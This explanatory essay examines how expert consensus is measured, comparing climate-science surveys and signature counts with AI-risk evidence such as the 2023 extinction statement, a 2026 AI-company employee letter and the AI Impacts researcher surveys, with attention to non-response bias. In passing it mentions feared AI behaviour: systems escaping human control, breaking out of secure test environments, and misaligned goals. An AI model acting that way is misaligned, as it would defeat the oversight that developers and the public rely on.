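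In August 2015, Rick Santorum, a candidate for the Republican presidential nomination, subtracted the 43% from 100% and said on television that 57% of climate scientists did not accept that carbon dioxide controls the climate. *Santorum's Climate Consensus Claims* (2015), a FactCheck.org article, reports that one of the survey's authors called this "absolutely false". PolitiFact, another fact-checker, also rated it false.

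The 57% consists of 1,071 people. Of these, 425 said that greenhouse gases caused more than half of the warming, but were less than 95% confident or gave no confidence level. About 410 gave undetermined answers. Only about 235, or 13% of all respondents, chose an answer of half or less. Santorum called all 1,071 dissenters, although almost twice as many of them agreed about the main cause as disagreed.

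The same rule would give an absurd result for the sun, the explanation sceptics most often propose. According to PBL, only 3.1% of the 1,561 people who answered the question about the sun said its share was more than half, while 40% said the share was unknown or that they did not know it. Santorum's reasoning would count that 40% among the 97% of climate scientists who supposedly reject the sun as the main cause.

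### The 77 specialists in Doran and Zimmerman's survey

Santorum also dismissed the 97% consensus as the result of a survey of only 77 scientists. He was referring to *Examining the Scientific Consensus on Climate Change* (Doran and Zimmerman, 2009), which had more than 3,000 respondents. The number is so small mainly because the 97% covers only the climate specialists among them.

Doran and Zimmerman contacted Earth scientists listed in a directory of university departments and government laboratories. Weather Underground, a weather website, reports that the pair approached more than 10,200 people and received 3,146 responses, a response rate of 30.7%. About 90% of the respondents worked in the United States. The most common specialities were geochemistry, geophysics and oceanography, and only about 5% named climate science as their field.

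| Stage | People |
|---|---|
| Invited | more than 10,200 |
| Responded | 3,146 |
| Named climate science as their field, with over half of their recent papers on climate change | 79 |
| Of those, counted for the second question | 77 |
| Answered yes | 75 |

The survey had two main questions, which MasterResource, an energy blog, quotes in full. Respondents first said whether average global temperatures had risen, fallen or remained relatively constant since before 1800. They then said whether human activity was "a significant contributing factor in changing mean global temperatures". The 97% figure comes from dividing the 75 specialists who answered yes to the second question by 77. Among all respondents, about 82% answered yes.

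The rise from 82% to 97% comes from counting a more expert group. Doran and Zimmerman also surveyed more than 3,000 other Earth scientists, so those people's views are known. Whether to leave them out depends on whose opinion one wants to measure. The 97% is more relevant for the views of people who study climate change, but it is much less precise because it comes from only 77 people. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 91% to nearly 100%.

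Two of the 79 specialists are missing from the second question, probably because they were never asked it. On the first question, 76 had said that temperatures had risen, so three had given another answer. The missing two had probably said that temperatures had remained relatively constant, since a question about what is changing temperatures makes little sense to someone who thinks they haven't changed.

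If so, their answers were not missing at random. Someone who sees no warming is unlikely to accept that people are causing it, so leaving such people out raises the consensus figure. Counting both as not agreeing lowers it from 97.4% to 94.9% (75 of 79). The effect is small here because almost all the specialists accepted that the planet had warmed. In a group with more doubters, the same order of questions could exclude much of the disagreement from the count.

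FactCheck.org responded to Santorum that several surveys of thousands of researchers had found agreement as high as 97% that human activity is "primarily responsible" for warming. But Doran and Zimmerman had asked only whether human activity was a significant contributor. A scientist who thought people had caused a third of the warming could have answered yes to their question, but that view would have counted as disagreement in the PBL survey.

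*Consensus on consensus*, a synthesis by Cook, Oreskes and colleagues, including Doran and Verheggen, reports agreement of 90% to 100% among publishing climate scientists across six studies. It attributes most of the variation to whom each team counted as an expert, how it defined the consensus and how it treated people or papers that took no position. The PBL survey's 90% is at the bottom of that range, and undetermined answers affect it much more than they affect the result from Doran and Zimmerman's specialists.

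### The repeat survey of 2019

Ten years after the first survey, Doran and a new team surveyed Earth scientists again. *Consensus revisited* (Myers, Doran and colleagues, 2021) reports agreement between 91% and 100%, generally higher among those with more expertise. Among self-identified meteorologists, agreement rose from 64% in the 2009 study to 91%.

Myers and colleagues identified 153 climate experts and confirmed their expertise independently, which was better than relying on respondents' own descriptions. In the PBL survey, among respondents whose Google Scholar records the team had, those who had signed statements against mainstream climate science reported more papers than their records suggested. Such overstatement would put some people in the wrong expertise group and lower the agreement among scientists counted as experienced.

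Of the 153 experts, 151 (98.7%) attributed the Earth's warming mostly to people, including all of those who had published at least 20 climate papers from 2015 to 2019. These results hardly depend on how undetermined answers are treated. If both remaining experts had been undecided, leaving them out would have raised the 98.7% by only 1.3 points, to 100%. In the PBL survey, leaving out undetermined answers changes the result by 19 points.

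The claim was also stronger than in 2009, when the wording was "a significant contributing factor" rather than "mostly because of human activity". The newer wording is close to the claim in the PBL survey's main question, but this time respondents did not have to choose a percentage range or separate greenhouse gases from aerosols. Verheggen had predicted in 2015 that far more than 66% of his respondents would have said yes to a simple question about the panel's statement. The later survey's result fits that prediction, although it came seven years after PBL's and covered a different group of scientists.

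Someone can therefore answer "I don't know" about the exact share of warming and still have a firm view on whether humans cause most of it. A survey can record both by first asking whether humans are the main cause and then asking for a percentage. PBL asked a similar follow-up about climate sensitivity, the amount of warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Respondents who gave no estimate had to say whether the value was unknown to science, unknown to them or missing for some other reason. PBL could also have asked the 410 or so respondents with undetermined answers about the cause of warming whether the greenhouse gas share was above or below half. Their answers could have settled most of the dispute over whether the figure is 65% or 84%.

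## Public statements: counting only those who signed

Jim Prall, whose database supplied about 2,000 of the names for the PBL survey, had earlier helped to count climate scientists by position without surveying them. In *Expert Credibility in Climate Change*, Anderegg, Prall and colleagues (2010) sorted 1,372 researchers mainly by the public statements they had signed. They reported that 97–98% of those who published most on climate accepted the conclusions of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). They did not count researchers who had signed nothing and had not contributed to the panel's 2007 report.

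Much of the evidence cited for concern among AI researchers also consists of signatures, particularly those on a 2023 statement about extinction and a July 2026 letter from employees of AI companies.

### How Anderegg and colleagues sorted the researchers

Anderegg and colleagues called researchers "convinced" if they appeared to accept that human greenhouse gas emissions had caused much of the warming of the past half century. They took 903 convinced researchers from five lists, which Prall names on his web page *Links to source documents*. The longest list contains the 619 contributing authors of the physical science volume of the IPCC's 2007 report. The others are a scientists' declaration from the time of the 2007 Bali climate talks (212 signers), two letters from Canadian meteorologists and oceanographers, and a complaint about a British television film, *The Great Global Warming Swindle*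 (37 signers).

The "unconvinced" were 472 people who, between 1992 and 2009, had signed statements disputing the IPCC's view. Three people were in both groups, so the total was 1,372 people. Anderegg and colleagues then used Google Scholar to count each person's climate publications, dropped everyone with fewer than 20, and ranked the remaining 908.

| Group | Convinced |
|---|---|
| All 1,372 | 66% |
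| The 908 with at least 20 climate publications | about 90% |
| The 200 with the most | 97.5% |
| The 100 with the most | 97% |
| The 50 with the most | 98% |

A third of the 1,372 were unconvinced, so the famous percentage depends on the ranking. About four fifths of the unconvinced had fewer than 20 climate publications, compared with under a tenth of the convinced. Dacey (2010), in *Climate change sceptics are less ‘credible’ scientists, finds survey*, obscured this split by writing that a survey of 1,372 climate scientists had found overwhelming support. Dacey also wrote that participants "were asked" whether the evidence convinced them, although the researchers had not been asked anything.

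More than half of the convinced group had not signed anything either. Of the 619 IPCC contributors, 117 had signed one of the four letters, so about 500 people counted as convinced just because they had contributed to the report. Anderegg and colleagues acknowledge that this is an assumption, but point out that only one of the 619 had signed an unconvinced statement and that anyone who rejected the report's main conclusions would probably have withdrawn. That seems reasonable, but it treats contributors' silence as agreement, while prolific scientists who doubted the IPCC's view were counted only if they had signed something.

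The figures also imply that about 400 people had signed a convinced letter, fewer than the 472 who had signed an unconvinced one. A plain count of signatures would have put agreement at 46%. Anderegg and colleagues say they repeated their analysis without relying on IPCC authorship and got similar results, so among the most published researchers the convinced must have been a large majority of signers too. But the 46% shows the risk of counting every signature equally, because it partly reflects how widely each side's organisers looked for names.

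### Researchers on no list

The journal that published the study also printed three letters of criticism. O'Neill and Boykoff (2010), in *Climate denier, skeptic, or contrarian?*, objected to the labels and warned that dividing researchers into two groups would polarise the debate. Anderegg, Prall and Harold (2010), in *Reply to O'Neill and Boykoff*, answered that they had labelled their two groups only "convinced" and "unconvinced". They conceded that their method could not distinguish different positions among the unconvinced.

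In another letter, Aarstad argued that the dominant view among climate scientists might not be the one later judged true. Anderegg, Prall and Harold (2010) answered in *Reply to Aarstad* that managing a risk is more relevant than waiting for that judgement, and that claims of groupthink lack data. The third letter, Bodenstein's *Regarding Anderegg et al. and climate change credibility* (2010), led to a further exchange about the relative sizes of the two communities.

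Critics elsewhere raised the problem of people who appeared on no list, and Anderegg and colleagues responded at length on the climate science blog RealClimate. They wrote that some employers forbid staff to sign public statements and some scientists refuse on principle, so "the undeclared are not necessarily undecided". They agreed that the study could not show what these people thought, and referred readers to two surveys with similar results. One was Doran and Zimmerman's, whose 97% comes from only 77 specialists. The other, by Rosenberg and colleagues, covered authors published in journals that feature climate research.

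Surveys are the right kind of evidence, because they can reach people who sign nothing. The claim about climate scientists in general rests on them, since the signatures cover few of those scientists. The study's 1,372 researchers are less than 5% of the 29,083 authors found in Cook and colleagues' literature search. Gavin and Eric, two climate scientists who wrote about the study on RealClimate, explained that so few scientists answer surveys that people who want to measure the consensus look for substitutes, which may not fit the claim in question.

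Signatures were an imperfect measure of scientists' views on the science. Other critics noted that the four letters used to count signers as convinced recommend policies, while IPCC reports do not. A physicist who accepted the science but disliked the policies had a reason not to sign. Old signatures were also a problem. One researcher complained that a statement he had signed in 1992 misrepresented his views. He was the only person in the top 50 counted as unconvinced, so reclassifying him would have raised the convinced share from 98% to 100%.

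Another objection was that only people who study the causes of warming should count. Anderegg and colleagues replied that this would shrink the convinced group substantially and leave almost nobody in the unconvinced one. They gave no numbers, but if they are right, the choice of experts matters less here than in Tol's dispute with Cook and colleagues.

### The 2023 statement on extinction

On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit organisation in San Francisco, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. Signers agree that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside other large risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The website DigitalRosh reported more than 350 signers early on, and the list stayed open to new ones.

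Signers did not have to be AI researchers. People could submit their names through a form, and the Center for AI Safety labelled them "AI Scientists" or "Other Notable Figures". More than a third of the first 50 names on its list have the second label. That group includes Bill Gates, a US congressman, a professor of constitutional law and the climate campaigner Bill McKibben. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) explains that staff verified signers by email or personal contact. This confirmed their identities but did not make them a sample of any profession.

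The sentence commits a signer to a priority but gives no probability. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand could sign because a small chance of so large a loss may deserve attention, while someone who puts it at one in ten could refuse, perhaps because they think the campaign will lead to bad regulation. The sentence also does not name a cause, so a signer might fear AI systems that escape human control, or people who use AI to make a biological weapon.

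The Center titled its press release "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War". That title compares the size of the two risks, but the signers had agreed only that both deserve priority.

Little is known about the people who did not sign. The press release mentions that Meta's leaders had not, but it gives no number for the people the Center approached, so readers cannot calculate a response rate from it. People may not have signed because they disagreed, disliked the wording, never sign petitions or had not heard of this one. The Center said that people can find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it wanted the statement to make this easier. If it was right, some people who agreed had not spoken up before the statement, and others may have stayed silent afterwards.

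### The 2026 letter from employees of AI companies

"Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026, had a narrower group of signers and a more cautious text. Only employees of companies that build the most advanced AI could sign, which excluded most university researchers. The letter had 1,134 signers at launch and 1,324 by 2 August (Willison, 2026). Counting non-signers as opposed on the first day would have been wrong for the 190 people who signed over the next five days.

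*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces the letter's text. The signers say there is "a real risk" that AI development speeds up beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. They don't mention extinction. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that they don't call for a stop or a pause either.

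People with very different views signed this text. Dean Ball of OpenAI wrote that he did not know whether or when it might be necessary to slow AI down, but wanted a plan in case it was. His colleague Leo Gao wrote that the world is in "a deadly race" and must coordinate to slow down if it is to survive. Another signer at OpenAI said he did not favour stopping. We can conclude that all three want the option of slowing down and see some risk of losing control, but we can't tell how likely any of them thinks a catastrophe is.

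thezvi thinks the letter was deliberately broad. He praises it for saying about as much as it could without losing important signers, and describes its phrase about addressing "emerging risks" as ambiguous on purpose. Nate Soares, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence, criticised the same phrase. He suspects that readers will think of AI models that break out of secure test environments, while signers have in mind AI that replaces humanity. Organisers can usually get more signatures by asking people to agree to less, so we may learn little about each signer's views from a long list.

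The list also includes people who are not researchers. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list that a GitHub user saved on launch day, shows a recruiter, an account executive, a content producer and a labour economist among the signers. Many others gave no job title, so the list doesn't show how many signers do research. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) calls the signers "AI researchers" in its headline but "tech workers" in its first sentence.

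Only employees of certain companies could sign, so we can estimate how many did not. Andrew Trask, whose figures thezvi quotes, compared the number of signatures on the evening of the launch with the companies' staff counts on LinkedIn.

| Company | Share who signed | Staff on LinkedIn | Signers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 5,567 | 546 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 10,473 | 350 |
| Google, including DeepMind | 1.9% | 10,219 | 199 |
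| All three | 4.2% | 26,259 | 1,095 |

These shares are rough because they rely on LinkedIn profiles rather than payroll records, and because the signers from Google include people outside its AI laboratory, such as a security officer in its cloud business. Support among the three companies' staff could be anywhere from 4% to 100%, since nobody recorded what the other 25,000 people thought.

The difference in signing rates between Anthropic and Google may reflect a difference of opinion, but company support may also have contributed. Anthropic endorsed the letter, and its chief executive and several of its founders had signed, so employees there may have been more likely to hear about it and more comfortable signing. At launch, 267 of the 1,134 signers (24%) were anonymous, which suggests that many supporters were reluctant to put their names to it. OpenAI also endorsed the letter, yet its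 staff signed at a third of Anthropic's rate, so a company's endorsement doesn't fully explain the differences.

The two AI lists can't simply be added together, because some people signed both. At least six of the first 50 people on the 2023 list also signed in 2026, including Dario Amodei, John Schulman and Ilya Sutskever. Meta's case also shows that little can be inferred from a missing name. Its leaders did not sign in 2023, but 62 of its employees, including its chief scientist, signed the 2026 letter at launch. The 2026 letter had a different text, and some of the people were different too.

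### Why a ratio needs two lists

Anderegg and colleagues could calculate a percentage only because opponents of the IPCC had written statements of their own. Neither AI text gave people a way to record disagreement. Everyone who signed the 2023 statement agrees with it, so agreement among signers is 100% whatever other researchers think.

In July 2023, BCS, the British professional body for computing, organised an opposing open letter that described AI as a force for good rather than a threat to humanity, and more than 1,300 people signed it. If we combine those names with the 350 or so on the Center's statement, 21% of the signers signed the one that gives priority to the risk of extinction. That percentage doesn't measure the opinion of AI researchers, because many of the people on both lists do other work and a professional body with a large membership can easily collect names.

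Even with suitable people on both lists, the ratio is right only if each side signs at the same rate. Let *p* be the share of a field that agrees with a claim, *f* the share of those people who sign for it, and *g* the share of the others who sign against it. Then

signers for / signers against = *pf* / (1 − *p*)*g*

If 90% of a field agrees but opponents are nine times as likely to sign, the two sides' lists of signers will be equally long. The climate lists show that something like this can happen, since they had more unconvinced signers than convinced ones. Anderegg and colleagues reduced the problem by comparing only people who had published many papers on climate. Someone could rank AI researchers by publications too, but publishing many papers on image recognition is weaker evidence of expertise on extinction than publishing many climate papers is of expertise on warming.

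Some petitions that seem to oppose each other address different questions. Willison mentions a letter defending open-weight models (AI systems that anyone can download and run) that appeared shortly before "Pacing the Frontier". Anthropic did not sign the open-weight letter. A person could consistently support both letters, so supporting one doesn't imply opposing the other.

### From signatures to a consensus

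Despite these limits, people quickly treat signatures as evidence of what the whole field thinks. When Anthropic endorsed "Pacing the Frontier", it said it was glad to see "broad agreement across the field". Neel Nanda, a Google DeepMind researcher who signed, said he was glad that "this is consensus across labs". By then, about 4% of the staff at the three largest contributors of signatures had signed. Nanda may have meant that senior people at rival companies agreed, which the list shows.

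*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a 2025 paper from MIRI, asserts a "broad consensus in the field" that catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its developers did not intend, is a significant threat. Its next sentence says that "hundreds of luminaries" signed the 2023 statement. But that statement doesn't mention misalignment, and some of the luminaries are not in the field.

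The paper then cites the views of Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited scientists in AI, and of the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. The concern of such important people is good evidence that the risk deserves consideration, but we can infer little from it about how many other researchers share that concern, because the paper selects people who have spoken about the danger. Its only evidence about ordinary researchers is a survey in which 38% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome a chance of at least 10%.

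MIRI's paper also mentions a late 2025 statement in favour of prohibiting superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developing it will be safe. Signing it requires a much stronger commitment than signing either of the other AI texts, so each signature gives more information about the signer's view. Tens of thousands of people signed, but the statement was also open to the public, so we can infer almost nothing from the total about the share of researchers who agree.

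### Signers compared with 20,000 researchers

To see how little a list establishes about a field, suppose that the field consists of the roughly 20,000 authors at six leading AI venues whom AI Impacts invited to a survey. Suppose also, generously, that all 350 early signers of the 2023 statement are among them. The signers are then 1.75% of the field. In the formula for total agreement, the silent share is 98.25%, and everyone else agrees:

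agreement = 0.0175 + 0.9825*q*

The share of the field that agrees with the statement could be anywhere from 1.75%, if no non-signers agree, to 100%, if they all do. For a majority of the field to agree, *q*, the share of non-signers who agree, would have to be at least about 49%. With no signatures it would have to be 50%, so the signatures lower the required share by about one percentage point.

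The 1.75% who signed is the share who agree multiplied by the share of those people who signed. The list gives only the product, so the low figure doesn't show that almost nobody agrees.

| If this share of the field agrees | then this share of those who agree signed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 35% |
| 50% | 3.5% |
| 95% | 1.8% |

All three rows fit the 350 signatures equally well. The sceptic's inference would be wrong for the IPCC contributors, only 19% of whom had signed any of the four convinced letters, although they had helped write the report that those letters supported. If AI researchers who agreed with the 2023 statement had signed at that rate, about 9% of the field would agree. But there is no reason to expect the same rate, because AI researchers who never heard of the statement could not have signed it.

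A list of signatories cannot show that nearly all researchers who have spoken publicly agree, because only those who agreed could sign. Some researchers have publicly rejected the concern, and estimating the share who agree would require counting them too.

A small survey of people who didn't sign would be more informative than another thousand signatures. It could ask 200 of the 20,000 authors, chosen at random, whether they agree with the 2023 sentence. Getting all 200 to answer would be hard, but if they did, the survey would estimate the share of all 20,000 who agree to within about seven percentage points.

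## The AI Impacts surveys: researchers who did not respond

The research project AI Impacts asked thousands of AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. A researcher who thinks the danger is negligible can answer 0%, so the results include disagreement, which a list of signatures can't. In the latest round, nine out of ten of the researchers contacted did not reply. The best-known claim drawn from these surveys, that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of human extinction, is based only on those who replied.

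### How AI Impacts chooses and questions researchers

Katja Grace, who leads the project, explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that her team lists everyone who published at certain leading venues in a given year and writes to every author whose address they can find. In 2022 the venues were two machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. Since 2023 the team has also included three more conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*.

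The list is therefore fixed before anyone knows what the people on it think. Less formal projects lack this advantage. Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes a 2026 series of interviews about superintelligence with 12 current and former employees of AI companies. The organisers found them through their own contacts and admit that those who agreed to take part were mostly people with something to say.

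The survey invitation doesn't mention risk. In 2023 it gave the topic as "the future of AI progress". AI Impacts announces the survey in advance, sends several reminders and pays respondents $50, all to attract people who have no particular interest in the subject.

AI Impacts has more questions than one person would be willing to answer, so it shows most of them to a random 5% to 50% of respondents. The question about extinction has three versions, and each respondent gets one at random:

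- The general version asks how likely it is that progress in AI will lead to human extinction or to a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity.
- The control version asks about the same outcomes, but only if they result from people's inability to control advanced AI.
- The century version is the general one limited to the next 100 years.

In 2023, nearly half of the respondents answered the general version and about a quarter answered each of the others. AI Impacts also asks all respondents about the chance of "extremely bad outcomes (e.g. human extinction)".

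| Round | People invited | Responses | Response rate | Median, general version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | 4,271 | 738 | 17% | 5% |
| October 2023 | about 20,000 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% |
| December 2024 | 19,874 | 2,052 | 10% | 10% |

The first round, in 2016, had 352 respondents, who gave extremely bad outcomes a median chance of 5%. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that the questions have hardly changed since then, so the rounds are fairly easy to compare.

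### The results from December 2024

AI Impacts did not publish the latest results until September 2026, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Portfolio, the 1,580 are the respondents left after AI Impacts removed 472 people it had invited by mistake. AI Impacts calls this the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, which is puzzling because its own 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents.

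The median answer to the general version was 10%, and the mean was 18.3%. AI Impacts also combined the answers to all three versions. Of the 1,489 respondents, 51% gave a chance of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

The median had doubled in a little over a year, but the mean rose much less. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which reuses the question, gives the 2023 mean as 16.2%. Many people answer in round numbers such as 5 and 10, so a median can jump from one to the other when only a few people change their minds. The 51% in 2024 was a narrow majority. If another 2% of respondents had answered below 10%, the combined median would have been below 10% too.

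Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute cited the survey in a November interview for TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026). He said the median view among the researchers surveyed was something like "a 10% chance that this technology kills us all". But the question also covers outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose power. Grace warns against shortening the result to a risk of extinction. She says some respondents wrote that they had other outcomes in mind, and that AI researchers seem to worry more about those than about extinction.

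Scher also described the result as the view of the researchers surveyed, which is accurate only if "surveyed" means the 7.5% of invited researchers who answered. Portfolio reports that researchers at the companies building the most advanced AI are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the six venues. Many of their researchers were never invited, so the response rate doesn't count them as nonrespondents.

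### The report that most researchers want to slow down

In early November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. The survey was almost certainly run by the technology publication Cybernews, not AI Impacts. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, Cybernews questioned 103 researchers online from 1 to 9 October 2026. Of these, 39.2% wanted to slow development, 15.7% wanted to suspend it temporarily and 25.5% wanted to keep the current pace.

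The first two groups add up to 55%. The percentages fit 102 answers, which would mean 56 people wanted to slow down or pause. Even if Cybernews had chosen the respondents at random, the margin of error would be about 10 points either way, too wide to establish a majority. Playtech does not report how many people were invited, so readers cannot calculate how many declined from its account.

In December 2024, AI Impacts found no majority when it asked which global pace of AI development over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic. Portfolio reports that 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. The share who chose a much slower pace had risen from 5% to 9%.

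The two results are compatible because the surveys were almost two years apart and asked different questions. Someone could be most optimistic about a slower pace without thinking that anyone should impose one. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* also points out that Cybernews ran its survey during a tense period, shortly after an Anthropic researcher had resigned over the danger of extinction. The two surveys are closer on severe outcomes. More than four in ten Cybernews respondents gave an AI-caused catastrophe this century at least a 10% chance, compared with 51% in the AI Impacts survey.

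### "Half of AI researchers"

The claim about half of AI researchers became popular after the 2022 round. It comes from the control version of the question, which had a median answer of 10%, so at least half of respondents gave a chance of 10% or more. But only 162 people answered that version, so a sceptic can say that "half of AI researchers" means about 81 of the 4,271 people AI Impacts contacted, or 2%.

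| Stage in 2022 | People | Lost since the previous stage | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contacted | 4,271 | | |
| Responded | 738 | 3,533 | Did not reply |
| Answered the control version | 162 | 576 | Random assignment to other questions |

The count of 81 people is fair, but the 2% does not distinguish people who never responded to the survey from respondents who did not answer this question. AI Impacts never showed the question to most of the 576 respondents missing from the last row. If it showed the control version to a quarter of respondents in 2022, as it did in 2023, only about 185 people were due to see it, and 162 of them answered. The other 23 or so skipped it or had stopped earlier, since some of the 738 responses were incomplete. On that assumption, random assignment accounts for about 96% of the 576 missing answers.

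People excluded at random should hold much the same views as those who remain, so the 162 can represent all 738 respondents, with a margin of error of about 8 points either way. The loss of 3,533 people at the first stage is far more serious because they chose not to respond, possibly for reasons connected with their views. If half of the respondents gave at least 10%, the share of all those contacted who would have done so could be anywhere from 9% to 91%.

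The figure of a half also doesn't depend much on the 162. In the same round, 48% of respondents to the question that AI Impacts asks everyone gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome.

A better objection to the control version is that its answers are inconsistent with those to the general version. Extinction caused by losing control of AI is only one kind of extinction caused by AI, so it can't be the more probable of the two. Yet respondents gave it a median of 10%, compared with 5% for the general version. Different people answered the two versions, so nobody contradicted themselves, and in 2022 the gap might have been chance. But AI Impacts found the same pattern in 2023 with far larger groups. Perhaps people find a disaster more likely when the question names a cause. In both years, "half" was right only for the control version, since slightly or clearly fewer than half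 of the respondents gave 10% or more on the other questions.

The 2024 round gives the claim a firmer basis, because the 51% comes from 1,489 people across all three versions of the question. It is accurate to say that half of the AI researchers who responded gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. The remaining dispute is about the researchers who did not respond.

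### Drop-outs and low response rates

AI Impacts published the 2023 round of its survey as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). According to Scientific American, the headlines about it were all variations of the claim that researchers think there is a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. Critics replied that many researchers had skipped the questions on extinction, quit the survey when they reached them, or never responded.

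Grace has a strong answer to the first two criticisms. In 2023, 95% of the people who answered at least one question reached the last page, and on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it. She also works out the worst case, in which the least worried 5% of respondents left early and the least worried 5% of those who remained skipped the second question about extinction. The true median would then be the answer now at the 45th percentile, which was still 5%.

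The same test works for 2024. Of the 1,580 respondents included in the analysis, 91 did not answer the extinction question. The 51% would fall to 48% if all 91 had answered below 10%, and rise to 54% if all 91 had answered 10% or higher.

Her answer on the response rate is weaker. She calls 15% typical or high for a survey of this kind and cites a 2003 analysis by Hamilton, in which the median rate across 199 surveys was 26%. Rates fell as invitation lists grew, to an expected 10% or so for lists of over 20,000 people, and tended to be lower for specialists such as scientists. She adds that O'Donovan and colleagues got only 4% from AI researchers. These comparisons show that AI Impacts did its work competently, but not that the people who replied resemble those who did not, because other surveys with low response rates may have the same problem.

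Her worst-case test also gives a very different result when applied to people who never replied. If the 90% who did not respond in 2024 were all less worried than every respondent, the true median would be a nonrespondent's answer, which is unknown.

Some critics make a more basic objection, that AI researchers have no special ability to forecast catastrophes, so we learn little from their probabilities. Grace agrees that the forecasts are unreliable, but thinks they are still useful for answering the frequent claim that nobody who works in AI is worried. The response rate hardly matters for that purpose, because about 760 researchers in the 2024 round put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more, which refutes the claim whatever the other 18,000 or so people think.

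### The bounds and the response ratio for 2024

For a claim about the whole field, we do need to know something about the silent. With a 10% response rate, the silent share *s* is 0.9, and *a*, the share of respondents who gave at least 10%, is 0.51. The formula for total agreement becomes

agreement = (0.1 × 0.51) + 0.9*q* = 0.051 + 0.9*q*

The bounds are therefore about 5% and 95%. The range given earlier for the same survey, 4% to 96%, is slightly wider because it includes everyone AI Impacts invited by mistake among the researchers who did not respond.

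It is hard to have an opinion about *q*, the share of silent researchers who would give at least 10%. A more natural question is how much more likely worried researchers are to reply than others. Call a researcher *worried* if he or she would give at least 10%, and let *r* be the worried researchers' response rate divided by everyone else's. The share of worried researchers among all those invited is then

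worried share = 0.51 / (0.51 + 0.49*r*)

If worried researchers were three times as likely to reply as other researchers, the survey's 51% would come from a field in which 26% are worried, since 0.51 / (0.51 + 3 × 0.49) = 0.26.

| Response ratio *r* | Worried who replied | Others who replied | Worried share of all invited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.6% | 15.1% | 68% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 51% |
| 1.5 | 12.5% | 8.3% | 41% |
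| 2 | 14.9% | 7.4% | 34% |
| 3 | 19.8% | 6.6% | 26% |
| 5 | 29.6% | 5.9% | 17% |
| 19 | nearly all | 5.2% | 5% |

As the table shows, the lower bound of 5% is very unlikely, because nearly every worried researcher in the field would have to have replied to a survey that most people ignore. Even for the worried share to be below 10%, worried researchers would have to be more than nine times as likely to reply as the others.

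A claim about a majority is far more fragile. If worried researchers were just 5% more likely to reply, the 51% among respondents would imply a share below half among all the researchers contacted, and no survey with a 10% response rate could rule out a difference that small. The survey therefore can't establish that the share is at least half, though "half of AI researchers" may well be true as a rough description.

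### Evidence on who replies

Some people decline because of their views, as Thomas Dietterich did after reading the questions. Grace relies mainly on the vague invitation to prevent this, but it has no effect on someone who has already opened the survey.

In the 2023 round, about 15% of the people who looked at any questions left without answering one. They could see only the first three pages before they had to give an answer, and only the third mentioned extinction. If the same share left in 2024, and all of them would have answered below 10%, including them would lower the worried share from 51% to 43% (0.85 × 51%). That is a noticeable fall, but it corresponds to a response ratio of only about 1.4, and many of these people must have left because they were busy or bored.

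The opposite problem is that AI safety researchers may be especially keen to reply. Grace thinks they probably are, and says a few people wrote to check that their safety-minded colleagues had been invited. But in 2023, only 10.3% of respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. If all of them were among the worried 51%, removing them would lower that figure to 45%. Removing them all goes too far, since some safety researchers do belong in the field.

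Together, the two adjustments give a worried share of 38%, equivalent to a response ratio of 1.7. The ratio would reach three only if the people who never opened the survey, the nonrespondents we know least about, were also much less worried than those who opened it.

Some non-respondents may have guessed what the survey was about. The invitation names the organisers and links to earlier rounds, although Grace says the linked pages don't give extinction much prominence. In 2022 she sent invitations with different affiliations and logos, including those of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. All the combinations of logos got response rates of 8–9% before reminders. She says this was not a careful experiment, because she was changing other parts of the invitation at the same time. It also measured only how many people replied, so it could not show whether a logo attracted worried researchers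 and put off an equal number of others.

In 2024 AI Impacts asked people why they didn't want to take part. Only 12 answered, and two gave reasons connected with their views: one objected to advocacy for slowing AI down, the other to the attention that long-term risks take away from systemic problems. From this and her other impressions, Grace suggests that opinion might explain something like 10% of non-response, though she doubts it is that high. If it did, and all those people would have answered below 10%, the worried share would fall from 51% to 46%, assuming the other non-respondents resembled those who replied. That is a small effect, as she says. But two out of 12 is compatible with a true share anywhere from 2% to 48%, and at the upper end the worried share would be about 29%.

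Grace also raises the possibility that someone who says they have no time would have found it if they had been more concerned. I think this is the most likely source of a large ratio, because it doesn't require researchers to be hostile to the survey or to know who sponsored it.

 It would apply to anyone who deleted the email because the future of AI didn't interest them.

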